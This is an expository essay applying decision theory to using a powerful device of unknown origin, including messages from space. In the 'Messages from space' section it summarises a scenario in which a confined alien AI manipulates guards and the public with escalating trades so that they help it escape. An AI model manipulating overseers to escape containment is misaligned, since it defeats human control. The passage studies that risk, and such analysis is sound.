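# Whether to use a powerful device of unknown origin when it could cause a catastrophe

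## The decision and its parts

Whether to use a powerful device of unknown origin is a problem in decision theory, the field of philosophy and economics that studies the reasoning behind choices. An agent (the finder) has a powerful device whose workings or origin it does not know. The device may be an object, a technology, or a message that contains instructions. Activating it may do great good, but it may also cause a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible outcome far worse than any other in the problem. The finder does not have clear odds for these outcomes, and someone else may activate the device first.

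Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, calls this kind of choice a "great downside dilemma". Human civilization must decide whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if things went well but could destroy civilization if they went badly. An ordinary downside dilemma is any decision in which one option promises benefits but carries a risk of significant harm, according to a summary of the paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The standard example is Russian roulette for money. Baum thinks humanity has already faced a great downside dilemma at least twice: before the first nuclear test in 1945, when some physicists worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and in 1974, when astronomers at Arecibo in Puerto Rico sent a message toward a distant star cluster without knowing whether a reply would be welcome.

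In the nuclear case, people had built the technology themselves and understood much of the physics. Someone who finds a device of unknown origin usually understands less about it. A closer match is a complex message from space. In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) argue that nobody could make such a message safe with certainty, and they think a risk-averse recipient would have to destroy it.

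### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists usually begin by laying a choice out as a table, which became standard practice after Leonard Savage's work of 1954. The rows are the acts open to the agent. The columns are states of the world, meaning facts the agent does not control and is unsure about. Each cell contains the outcome of taking that act in that state. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Thoma uses the example of choosing between a year on a boat and a year at home. The boat is either seaworthy or not, so the top row contains a year afloat without storm damage and a year afloat with it. The bottom row contains "life as usual" in both columns, because the boat's condition does not affect someone who stays ashore.

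The smallest workable table for the device has two columns, one where the device is benign and will do what the finder hopes, and one where it is dangerous and will cause a catastrophe if anyone activates it.

These columns need to describe the device rather than the future, because using the device changes how likely civilization is to survive. If the finder instead took "civilization survives the century" and "civilization does not" as the two states, using the device would wrongly seem to be the better act whatever happens, since a surviving civilization is better off with the device's benefits, and if civilization perishes, the difference hardly matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the problem with a smoker who sorts her possible futures by how long she lives, even though smoking affects her lifespan. Savage's theory requires her to sort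 them by how her body would react to smoking, which she cannot choose.

The finder has four acts available:

- Use: activate the device.
- Study: investigate it first, and choose afterwards.
- Withhold: keep it secured and unused.
- Destroy: make it unusable for everyone.

Using the device and withholding it are the only options that fit easily into a table with two columns. Studying it begins a sequence of a choice, some evidence and another choice, which decision theorists normally draw as a tree. Destroying the device has the same result as withholding it if the finder never changes its mind and nobody else can get the device. Otherwise, the finder or a thief could still activate a withheld device later.

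### Credence, utility and expected value

To compare the rows, the finder needs credences and utilities. A credence is the probability that an agent assigns to a claim, such as that the device is dangerous. A utility measures how good or bad an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected value of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Thoma gives the boat a 50% chance of being seaworthy and sets the utilities at 200 for a year afloat without damage, 20 for a year afloat with damage and 100 for staying at home. Living on the boat then has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, compared with 100 for staying at home. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox view, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected value.

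The usual way to measure utilities, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to use a person's preferences between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least and Bangkok somewhere in between. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful.

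Utility is therefore not a count of lives or money. Baum imagines an artificial general intelligence, a machine that is intelligent across a wide range of domains, with a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of doubling the human population without lowering anyone's quality of life. The expected population is the same with or without the machine. Baum asks, without answering, whether humanity should be indifferent about launching it. If someone who follows expected utility theory would refuse at those odds, they consider the loss in utility from extinction larger than the gain from doubling the population.

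### A worked example

Suppose not using the device is worth 0, a device that works is worth +100, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. These figures are invented, but the decision does involve a large possible gain and a much larger possible loss. Let p be the probability the finder assigns to the device being dangerous.

| | Device is benign (probability 1 − p) | Device is dangerous (probability p) | Expected value |
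|---|---|---|---|
| Use | +100 | −1,000 | 100 − 1,100p |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row comes from 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p, which simplifies to 100 − 1,100p. Each percentage point of danger lowers the expected value of using the device by 11. The two acts have equal expected value when 100 − 1,100p = 0, which gives a break-even probability of p = 1/11, or about 9.1%. Using the device has the higher expected value only when p is below this. In general, the break-even probability equals the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, here 100/(100 + 1,000).

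At p = 2%, the expected value of using the device is +78. At p = 20%, it is −120. Both credences might seem reasonable for an object nobody understands, but they lead to opposite decisions.

On the gambling method, a utility of −1,000 for the catastrophe means, given the other two utilities, that the finder would be indifferent between leaving the device alone and taking a 1 in 11 chance of catastrophe for the sake of the benefit. Anyone unsure whether −1,000 is the right figure can consider how high the chance of catastrophe would have to be before they walked away. If 1 in 11 sounds reckless, the catastrophe belongs lower on the scale. Changing the units makes no difference. Doubling every utility and adding 50 gives 250, 50 and −1,950, and the break-even probability is still 1/11.

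The example assumes that some break-even probability above zero exists, an assumption decision theorists call Continuity. It implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, is worth taking for any gain, however modest. Many people say they would accept no chance of death for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The argument may not carry over from one death to the end of civilization, and Baum raises the possibility that no risk of that kind is small enough to justify taking. Putting any finite number in the catastrophe cell rules out that possibility from the start.

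### Risk, ambiguity and outcomes nobody has thought of

The economist Knight (1921) distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. In cases of risk, people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, as insurers do. In cases of uncertainty, they cannot know this, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group of instances. Using the device is a case of uncertainty because there is no group of similar devices from which to work out how often they go wrong.

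Terms have shifted since Knight, and writers still disagree on them. Thoma reports a scheme in which "ambiguity" means that an agent can assign probabilities to some states but not to others. The finder's case better suits a broader sense, in which ambiguity is uncertainty where the evidence does not fix a single probability. It is commonly represented by giving the agent a set of probabilities instead of one. If the finder's evidence fits any p from 2% to 20%, the expected value of using the device ranges from +78 to −120, and picking the option with the higher expected value no longer settles whether to use it. Theorists have proposed several conflicting rules for that situation.

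Knight thought that whether uncertainty can be measured makes no difference to how a person acts in a single isolated case, because the person forms an estimate and treats it like any other probability. He added that few decisions are really isolated, but he made an exception for those that stake a person's whole fortune or life. The finder's decision looks like one of these exceptions, so on Knight's account the finder would make a best guess for p and use it in the calculation.

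That seems right only if the finder must decide immediately. Suppose two finders both put p at 8%, one based on a long record with similar devices and the other on a hunch. Both get an expected value of +12. But the finder with the hunch has far more reason to expect that a little investigation would change its estimate, possibly to above 9.1%, so it has more reason to investigate before using the device.

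Under both risk and ambiguity, the finder takes the columns of the table as given, but it may be unaware of some possibilities. The device could do something other than what the finder hopes for or the catastrophe it fears. A finder who suspects this can add a column for whatever it has missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by de Canson that an agent should always give such a column some probability. That probability and the column's utilities are hard to set because the finder, by definition, cannot describe what would happen there.

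### Why withholding is also a choice

The row of zeros in the table represents leaving the device alone, the baseline from which the finder measures everything else. The zeros do not mean that nothing happens in that case, since life without the device may be good, poor or dangerous.

The decision also depends on how bad life is without the device. Baum guesses that most of his readers would not play Russian roulette for a million dollars, but someone who is broke and has an illness that the money might cure has less to lose and more to gain, and might reasonably reconsider. If a working device is still worth +100 and a catastrophe −1,000, but life without the device has fallen to −100, the break-even probability doubles to 2/11, or about 18.2%. A device with a 15% chance of being dangerous, which was worth leaving alone before, is now worth using. Baum applies this reasoning to artificial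 general intelligence and concludes that improving conditions generally makes people less tempted by desperate gambles.

Not using the device can even end in the catastrophe that abstaining was meant to avoid. Baum supposes that a machine has a 50% chance of killing everyone, while without it humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. In the terms of the example, launching the machine has an expected value of 100 − 550 = −450, and abstaining has one of −600. Both are very bad, but launching is less so. This calculation assumes that a working machine would remove the other threats, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Baum does not conclude that anyone should launch, and says that it would depend on the details.

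These cases count against a popular version of the precautionary principle, which is to assume the worst about anything uncertain until someone proves otherwise. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik objects that this is arbitrary. Regulators who followed it would treat two pesticides alike even if early tests suggested that one very probably causes cancer and showed no such sign for the other. He would rather assign them rough probabilities, say 0.9 and 0.4, and weigh the risks of acting against those of not acting. For the finder, assuming the worst means setting p at 100% for every device and ignoring good evidence of safety until it amounts to proof. It also doesn't help the finder decide when withholding might end in disaster too, since the worst case is then −1,000 in both rows.

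Tomasik thinks that expected value itself is a reason to go slowly with new and transformative technologies. If the technology works, people can have it for billions of years, so little is lost by waiting, whereas the harm from a failure might never end. This argument supports patience but still allows for using the device eventually.

### What the simple sum leaves out

Savage distinguished "grand world" problems, which specify everything that might matter to the agent, from the simplified "small world" problems that people actually solve. Thoma reports the philosopher James Joyce's view that relying on the small version is rational to the extent that the agent has good grounds to believe the full version would give the same answer. The table above is a very small world, and a finder has at least four reasons to doubt that the full version would agree with it.

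1. Where p comes from. The formula gives +78 for a 2% that rests on well-tested physics and +78 for a 2% that somebody made up.
2. What the finder can learn first. The table compares using the device now with leaving it alone. It has no row for a month of tests followed by a better-informed choice.
3. What the finder cannot undo. Withholding today leaves all four options open tomorrow. Destroying the device rules out its benefits for good, and after a catastrophe there are no further choices to make.
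4. What others will do. The zeros in the bottom row hold only if the device stays unused when the finder withholds it. If somebody else can activate it, the −1,000 may turn up in that row as well.

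## What can be believed about a device of unknown origin

The table in the worked example needs a value for p, the probability that the device is dangerous, but it is hard to see where that value could come from when the device's origin is unknown. In *Probability and radical uncertainty*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, David Chapman describes this difficulty using two boxes that take coins.

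The first box is blue and sometimes pays out twice the value of the coin put into it. The player doesn't know the chance of a payout, but does know that it is fixed and that every value from 0 to 0.9 is equally likely. The average chance is 0.45, so a $1 coin returns $0.90 on average. The second box is black, with runes on a sealed faceplate. It might play music at ear-splitting volume, print a noodle recipe in Chinese or sprout six mechanical legs. Chapman suggests that asking for the probability that it pays $2 may be meaningless.

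One response is to add probabilities about probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that Chapman described the blue box truthfully, and assumes that otherwise it never pays. The chance of a payout then falls to 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36. But they may also be unsure of the 80%, and of any probability they attach to it, without end. A commenter pointed out that these layers make no difference to a single bet, since someone split evenly between a 20% and a 30% chance of finding a diamond can use 25%. Averaging stops the regress, but it doesn't help with the black box, because the player has no complete list of outcomes to attach probabilities to.

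Other readers suggested ways to decide anyway. One argued that the player only has to judge whether inserting a coin is good or bad overall, which doesn't require guessing what the box will do. The finder of a device would only have to judge whether the chance of catastrophe is above or below 1 in 11, not whether a benign device is a power source or a library. That question is narrower, but the finder still needs some grounds for answering it.

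Another reader would sort the possibilities under broad headings and add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". The player would estimate its probability from how often, in their experience, an unfamiliar problem had an answer they had never considered. If the player later has to add a heading, its probability comes out of the catch-all. But needing a new heading also suggests that the situation is stranger than the player thought, so the catch-all should regain some probability.

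Others recommended running away, arguing that the vast majority of possible states of the world are bad, so a box that could do anything would probably do something terrible.

### Found objects are not random objects

That argument would work if the device were a random draw from everything physically possible. But most random arrangements of matter would not stay inert until someone pressed a button. Commenters joked that they would be high-energy plasma, or would destroy the universe immediately. A finder who has had the device on a table for a week already knows it isn't one of those arrangements.

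A device with a working mechanism probably had a maker, who probably had a purpose. Similarly, Chapman reminded readers that he had given them the box and might not have picked it at random. This doesn't show that the box is safe, since people build weapons on purpose too. One reader thought Chapman was hiding something because he called the box interesting.

A more promising suggestion was to start from ordinary knowledge of boxes and of the people who hand them out. Most boxes with a slot do nothing when someone inserts a coin, and some give out gumballs. Another commenter added that nearly all the objects they had seen with sinister markings were ornamental. Chapman said this approach came closest, of the comments so far, to the answer he had in mind. It works less well for a powerful device, because the finder has to decide which familiar objects the device resembles. The finder could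 compare it to abandoned machinery, which is mostly harmless, or to unexploded shells, which are not, and may have no good reason to prefer either comparison.

### Equal odds depend on the list

The principle of indifference gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. It works well for dice because the faces are physically alike, which is a positive reason to treat them equally. A finder who merely lacks information about a device has no such reason, and the probabilities the finder assigns will depend on how the possibilities are divided up.

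One reader in the thread outlined three possibilities: a box that dispenses money, a music box and a bomb. If the three are equally likely, the chance of a bomb is 1/3. The reader also divided the music boxes into opera, country and yodelling. If those count as separate possibilities and all five are equally likely, the chance of a bomb falls to 1/5, although nobody has learned anything about the box.

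How the finder divides up the possibilities can reverse its decision. Suppose it thinks of eleven harmless functions and one catastrophic one. If it treats all twelve as equally likely, the probability of catastrophe, p, is 1/12, or about 8.3%, and using the device is slightly better than withholding it if every harmless function counts as a success. If the finder then splits the catastrophe into an explosion and a plague, and treats all thirteen possibilities as equally likely, p becomes 2/13, or about 15.4%, and withholding the device is much better.

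People's actual judgments can similarly depend on descriptions. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) discusses a model by the economists Ahn and Ergin in which the probability an agent gives an event depends on how finely the agent divides it. The probabilities of the parts can add up to more than the agent gave the whole event. A finder who asks an imaginative engineer to list everything that could go wrong may therefore become more worried, even if the engineer knows nothing new about the device.

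### The weight of what nobody has listed

Economists call it unawareness when an agent has not thought of a possibility. The catch-all hypothesis, that none of the listed possibilities is true, allows for this, and it can matter more than everything on the list.

Suppose the finder gives 90% to the hypotheses it has listed, which together carry a 2% risk of catastrophe, and 10% to the catch-all. The listed hypotheses contribute 0.9 × 2% = 1.8 percentage points to the total risk. The rest depends on how many of the unlisted cases are catastrophic:

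| Share of unlisted cases that are catastrophic | Total risk | Expected value of using the device |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8% + 5% = 6.8% | +25.2 |
| Four fifths | 1.8% + 8% = 9.8% | −7.8 |

The break-even share of unlisted cases that are catastrophic is about 73%. It is hard to imagine evidence a finder could use to determine whether the true share is above or below that. Research on the listed hypotheses wouldn't help much, since reducing their risk from 2% to zero would lower the overall risk by only 1.8 points. The table generously counts every unlisted case that isn't catastrophic as a full success, but counting those cases as worth nothing lowers the break-even share only to about 70%.

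Past surprises can help set the 10%, as the reader in Chapman's thread proposed, but they are a poor guide to the share that would be catastrophic, because a surprise that ended civilization would have left nobody to record it.

Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, interpret precaution as a rule of thumb for people who may face unfavourable surprises. They argue that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks alone will overvalue an option that depends heavily on unknown ones. The argument depends on that assumption, and an unpleasant surprise need not be catastrophic. Europe survived syphilis, for example, which Karni and Vierø cite as an outcome that Europeans could not have considered before it reached them from the New World. Grant and Quiggin also don't recommend refusing every option that is open to surprises.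 A pilot project, for example, may limit the loss enough to be worth trying.

The finder can also overlook a harm when they know of both the action and the outcome but not the connection between them. In another of Karni and Vierø's examples, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. Precautions taken in storing a device could also have unexpected effects.

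### Learning of a new possibility

In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, evidence rules out some of the possibilities an agent started with, and the agent redistributes their probability among the rest. Discovering a new possibility makes the list longer instead. Under Karni and Vierø's rule for this case, "reverse Bayesianism", the agent gives the new possibility some probability from each old one in proportion to what it had, so the ratios among the old ones stay the same.

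For instance, a finder assigns a 60% probability to the device being a power source, 30% to an archive and 10% to a weapon. It then realises that the device might be a beacon that calls its makers, and assigns this 20%. The other three fall to 48%, 24% and 8%, still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. The rule of keeping these ratios fixed preserves the finder's earlier work, but it doesn't determine the beacon's probability, which is the number the finder most needs in this case.

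Keeping the ratios fixed is also a mistake when the discovery is evidence about the old possibilities. If the finder thinks of a beacon because it has found an antenna, the antenna may also be evidence against a power source. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) handles this by having the agent first expand its list with the old ratios intact, then update on the evidence in the usual way, which can change the ratios.

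Another limitation of Karni and Vierø's original model is that the agent always believes its current list is complete, however often it has been wrong. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014) corrects this by giving "none of the above" both a probability and a utility. Its example is a patient choosing between an established medicine and a new one that has done better in tests. Either could in principle succeed, fail or have an effect nobody has described, but long use has convinced the patient that the established medicine has no unknown effects. The choice then depends partly on the utility the patient gives to an unknown effect of the new medicine, which is low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone it excites.

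This describes how people choose, but it is less useful as advice. The utility represents the patient's attitude, not evidence about side effects, so a bold finder and a timid one could have the same evidence and still disagree.

Discoveries can make the catch-all smaller or larger. Karni and Vierø point out that exploring the Earth left fewer places to explore, while discovering the structure of DNA made people realise how much more they didn't know. A month of tests on the device could easily make the catch-all larger.

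Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, avoid giving a probability to the catch-all state, which stands for anything without a label. In standard theory a state is either possible or not, and the agent divides its probability among the possible ones. Dominitz and Manski instead give each state, including the catch-all, a degree of membership between 0 and 1, where 0 means completely impossible. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, so the agent can take a strange possibility more seriously without taking the familiar ones less seriously. For the catch-all, which they call the "residual" state, the agent only sets limits on how much better or worse one act could be than another.

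If the earlier weights are used as degrees of membership, a benign device gets 0.882, a dangerous one 0.018 and the residual 0.1. On the labelled states, using the device is ahead by 88.2 − 18 = 70.2. Since the residual has a weight of 0.1, it reverses this only if using the device is more than 702 worse than withholding it there. The average losses in the unlisted cases in the table above are 450 and 780, one below 702 and one above it. A finder who is confident that the loss would stay below 702 should use the device. A finder who can say only that the result lies somewhere between full success and catastrophe can't use the method to rank the options, and has to fall back on a rule for choosing under ambiguity.

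The method doesn't solve the problem for a finder who knows nothing about the unlisted cases, though it avoids hiding that ignorance in a made-up share. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may also struggle to choose a degree of membership for the residual. They mention a study by Cogley and Sargent that treats the US Federal Reserve as weighing three models of the economy from 1960 onwards. Economists had not yet developed two of the models in 1960, but Cogley and Sargent gave each of those two a starting probability of 1%. Dominitz and Manski think that both belonged in the residual, whose contents are much easier to list afterwards.

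### When the source has motives

If someone made or sent the device, the finder can also reason about what they wanted. Suppose the source has a 10% chance of being hostile, and that hostile sources send dangerous devices and honest ones send benign devices. Then p is 10%, just above break-even, and using the device has an expected value of −10.

Now the source says that the device is safe. Honest sources say this 90% of the time, but hostile ones say it 95% of the time, because they want the finder to use the device. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the source is hostile becomes

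(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.905 ≈ 10.5%.

The assurance has made things very slightly worse. What matters is how much more often one kind of source would provide the evidence than the other. A proof of safety that honest sources can supply 90% of the time and hostile ones only 10% of the time is much more informative:

| What the finder observes | If honest | If hostile | Probability the source is hostile | Expected value of using |
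|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 10% | −10 |
| An assurance | 90% | 95% | 10.5% | −15 |
| No assurance | 10% | 5% | 5.3% | +42 |
| A proof | 90% | 10% | 1.2% | +87 |
| No proof when asked for one | 10% | 90% | 50% | −450 |

The frequencies are invented, but the last row suggests that a proof is worth asking for even if the finder doubts it will get one. If the source fails to supply it, the finder should go from thinking the source is probably honest to thinking it is equally likely to be dishonest.

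A reader of Chapman's post proposed testing the black box by handing Chapman a coin and asking him to put it in the box himself. If he refused, that would be evidence that the box harms people who use it. Chapman called the idea excellent. But the test depends on the giver being present and vulnerable to the same harm, and the maker of a found device may be long gone.

The table's figures also depend on honest sources understanding what their devices would do to the finder. If one honest source in ten has misjudged this, the risk after a proof rises from 1.2% to about 11.1%, and withholding is again the better choice. A proof that addresses only the source's intentions doesn't rule out such a mistake. Even a proof about the device itself helps only if the finder can check it correctly.

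Someone who tells an agent about a new possibility may do so strategically. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) therefore objects that simply adding the possibility and keeping the ratios between the old possibilities' probabilities can conflict with what the agent knows about that person's incentives. If a stranger mentions that the device might cure cancer, the finder should consider why the stranger brought it up, as well as whether it is true.

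A device of unknown origin may not come from anyone with motives. In the short story *That Alien Message*, stars across the galaxy begin to flicker in a pattern timed for observers on Earth, and most people immediately call it a message. A few careful thinkers object that this assumes too much about the cause, which might be some evolutionary process that happens to respond to intelligence. They add that anyone who could make stars flicker would have easier ways to talk. Someone who finds a device and divides its possible sources into honest and hostile also needs a category for everything else.

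### Messages from space

A message from an extraterrestrial civilization is the hardest case, because the recipient cannot question the sender, has no record of similar senders and may have to follow its instructions to find out what they do. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) reports that Robert Carrigan, a physicist at Fermilab, warned people to try to work out what a sender wants before they get far into its message. But reading the message may be the only way to learn what the sender wants.

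Hippke and Learned point out that a simple image can be printed on paper, where any harm would come from its meaning. A long or compressed message needs a computer, and the instructions for decompressing it are themselves code that the sender wrote. Carrigan had proposed running such code on isolated machines, but Hippke and Learned think that no isolation is perfect. They imagine a message that opens with "We are friends" and offers a galactic library in the form of an artificial intelligence. The recipients run it on a computer on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to end the experiment.

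The main weakness in confining the system is that it might persuade the people who talk to it to help it escape. It might offer a cure for cancer in exchange for 10% more computing capacity, which seems reasonable, and then propose another trade. The cure might turn out to be blueprints for tiny machines that nobody understands. A guard with a dying daughter might be tempted to help the system. If news of the experiment leaked, a public movement might demand the system's release. Hippke and Learned conclude that if there is some chance of escape in every period, the system will eventually get out.

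That conclusion holds only if the experiment continues indefinitely and the chance of escape doesn't shrink towards zero. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of an escape is about 40% over fifty years, but only 1% if the recipients destroy the computer after the first year. So the argument shows, as Hippke and Learned intended, that containment can't be certain, but it doesn't show that a short, limited look would be very dangerous.

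Shostak (2018), in *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet*, doubts that there is much of a threat. He makes four objections:

- Aliens more than 40 light-years away would not know that humans have personal computers, let alone which operating system to attack.
- A civilization powerful enough to threaten humanity would not need its help. He compares it to modern humans threatening Neanderthals with nuclear war to get their cars washed.
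- Current receivers average incoming signals over seconds or minutes, which would erase any harmful content.
- People would probably not understand the message, just as Marconi would not have understood a digital TV signal.

The first objection works against a computer virus but not against the friendly library, because the recipients would build a machine to the sender's specification. Averaging protects people only until they detect something interesting and build a receiver that records the details. As for power, Hippke and Learned note that sending a message is cheaper than sending battleships, so a civilization that could easily win a war nearby might still prefer to use a trick against a target many light-years away. The fourth objection lowers the chance of any benefit as well as the chance of harm, so the break-even probability stays about the same.

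None of this establishes how likely a hostile sender is. *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (2022) says an approximate figure is urgently needed, because fear of such civilizations has discouraged serious attempts to message potentially habitable planets. A commenter on *Could a single alien message destroy us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a reason to expect friendly senders. If humanity committed to sending only friendly messages, it could infer that many other civilizations had made the same choice when they were in the same position. The inference holds only to the extent that they reason as humans do, which is much of what the recipient doesn't know.

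The same commenter doubts that a 10% chance of an unfriendly sender is enough reason not to read a message, since humanity is already in danger from artificial intelligence and a friendly message could help it survive. In the worked example, a 10% risk is too high to justify using the device when life without it is worth 0, but not in the earlier case, where that value had fallen to −100.

Despite the title of their paper, Hippke and Learned also favor reading the message. They advise only the risk-averse to destroy it. They "strongly encourage" everyone else to read it, because they believe the risk is very small and the potential benefit very large. They don't estimate either, so their recommendation rests on their judgment that hostile senders are rare.

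## How far to trust a calculation that the device is safe

Suppose a team of physicists studies the device and puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that nobody should simply adopt a figure like this, because it is only the chance of a catastrophe if the physicists' argument is sound. It can't include the chance that they made a mistake without noticing.

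Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". The first term is the risk the physicists calculated, weighted by the chance that they are right. The second is the risk if they are wrong, weighted by the chance of that.

Suppose that one in a thousand arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and that if this argument is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a hundred. The total chance of a catastrophe is then 0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about one in 100,000. This is ten thousand times the physicists' figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If they refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

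This correction doesn't change the decision in the worked example, because both probabilities are far below the break-even probability of 9.1%. It matters when the stakes are higher. If the catastrophe were valued at −1 billion instead of −1,000, the expected value of using the device would be about +99 with a one in a billion chance of catastrophe and about −9,900 with a one in 100,000 chance.

The correction also matters at the original stakes if the safety argument is much weaker, which is likely when nobody understands the device. If there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is at least 12%, and it is better not to use the device.

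### Guessing the chance of a flaw

An obvious objection is that the two added numbers are guesses. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to find accurate values for them. In their own example they use one in a thousand for both, which gives a total of about one in a million. The result depends heavily on the guess, as the table shows for an argument with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed:

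| Risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |

But ignoring the second term is also a guess, because it assumes the term is zero. To keep the total anywhere near one in a billion, the finder would have to believe the figure in the last row and would need a separate argument for it. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how little reassurance a single argument can give than for estimating the risk.

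Retractions and medical errors give some evidence of how often careful work contains mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one and ten papers in a thousand if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws should be higher. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. Most errors wouldn't overturn a paper's conclusion, and people calculating the risk of a catastrophe presumably check their work more carefully than most. Even so, these rates make it hard to believe that only one in a million of their arguments is flawed.

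To estimate the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is unsound, the finder could start from its credence in a catastrophe before it heard the argument, since learning that the argument is worthless would roughly return it to that credence. If that credence was 20%, and the argument rules out a catastrophe when sound, the finder needs to be at least 55% confident that the argument is sound before using the device.

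Another objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as well as raise it. It could lower a middling estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Others worry that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. These risks don't cancel out for a powerful device, because activating it is much more likely to have large effects than leaving it in a locked room.

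### Three places for a mistake

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general science, such as the law of gravity. The model applies the theory to a particular case, for instance by deciding which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculations produce a number. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose.

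Mistakes in both calculation and theory have misled capable people. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used Imperial units and another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody then knew that radioactivity supplies additional heat.

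Rechecking the arithmetic can catch errors in the calculation, but not in the theory behind it. The theory is the greater worry with a device of unknown origin, because the device may work by physics the finder doesn't know.

### Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could heat the air enough to start a fusion reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Teller and his colleagues Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin argued against this in a classified report in 1946, a year after the first nuclear test (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

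The reaction can spread only if newly heated air gains energy faster than it loses it. The gain would come mainly from pairs of nitrogen nuclei fusing, and the loss mainly from hot electrons, which give off X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of the loss to the gain the "safety factor". If the ratio is above 1, the reaction dies out. They found that it stayed above 1 at every temperature they considered, although it shrank as the air got hotter.

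Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists estimated it from the size of the nuclei. Where they were unsure, their policy was to make the most dangerous assumption. Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they still left open a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way. They thought further work was highly desirable because their argument was complex and good experimental evidence was lacking. They warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide.

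The report's conclusion was right. According to Wiescher and Langanke, experiments at Oak Ridge in the 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed, and in 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb without igniting the atmosphere. But the report missed a reaction that had a worldwide effect, though one unrelated to ignition. Neutrons from nuclear explosions turned atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon, and by the 1960s tests had doubled its concentration in the air.

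Before the first test, there was even less evidence. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, had estimated that ignition was very unlikely, but without measurements of nitrogen fusion the physicists couldn't rule it out. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets hours before the explosion on whether it would destroy the world.

The best-known figure from this episode is also the most doubtful. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* cites a 1959 article in which the writer Pearl Buck said that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, decided work should continue only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times lower.

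Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, since the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. When he asked Bethe about the number in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent still thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected Buck's article.

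If three in a million was the highest risk Compton would accept, the break-even formula implies that he considered the catastrophe about 333,000 times as bad as the bomb was good, whatever the actual risk was. He would have set this limit at a time when he feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

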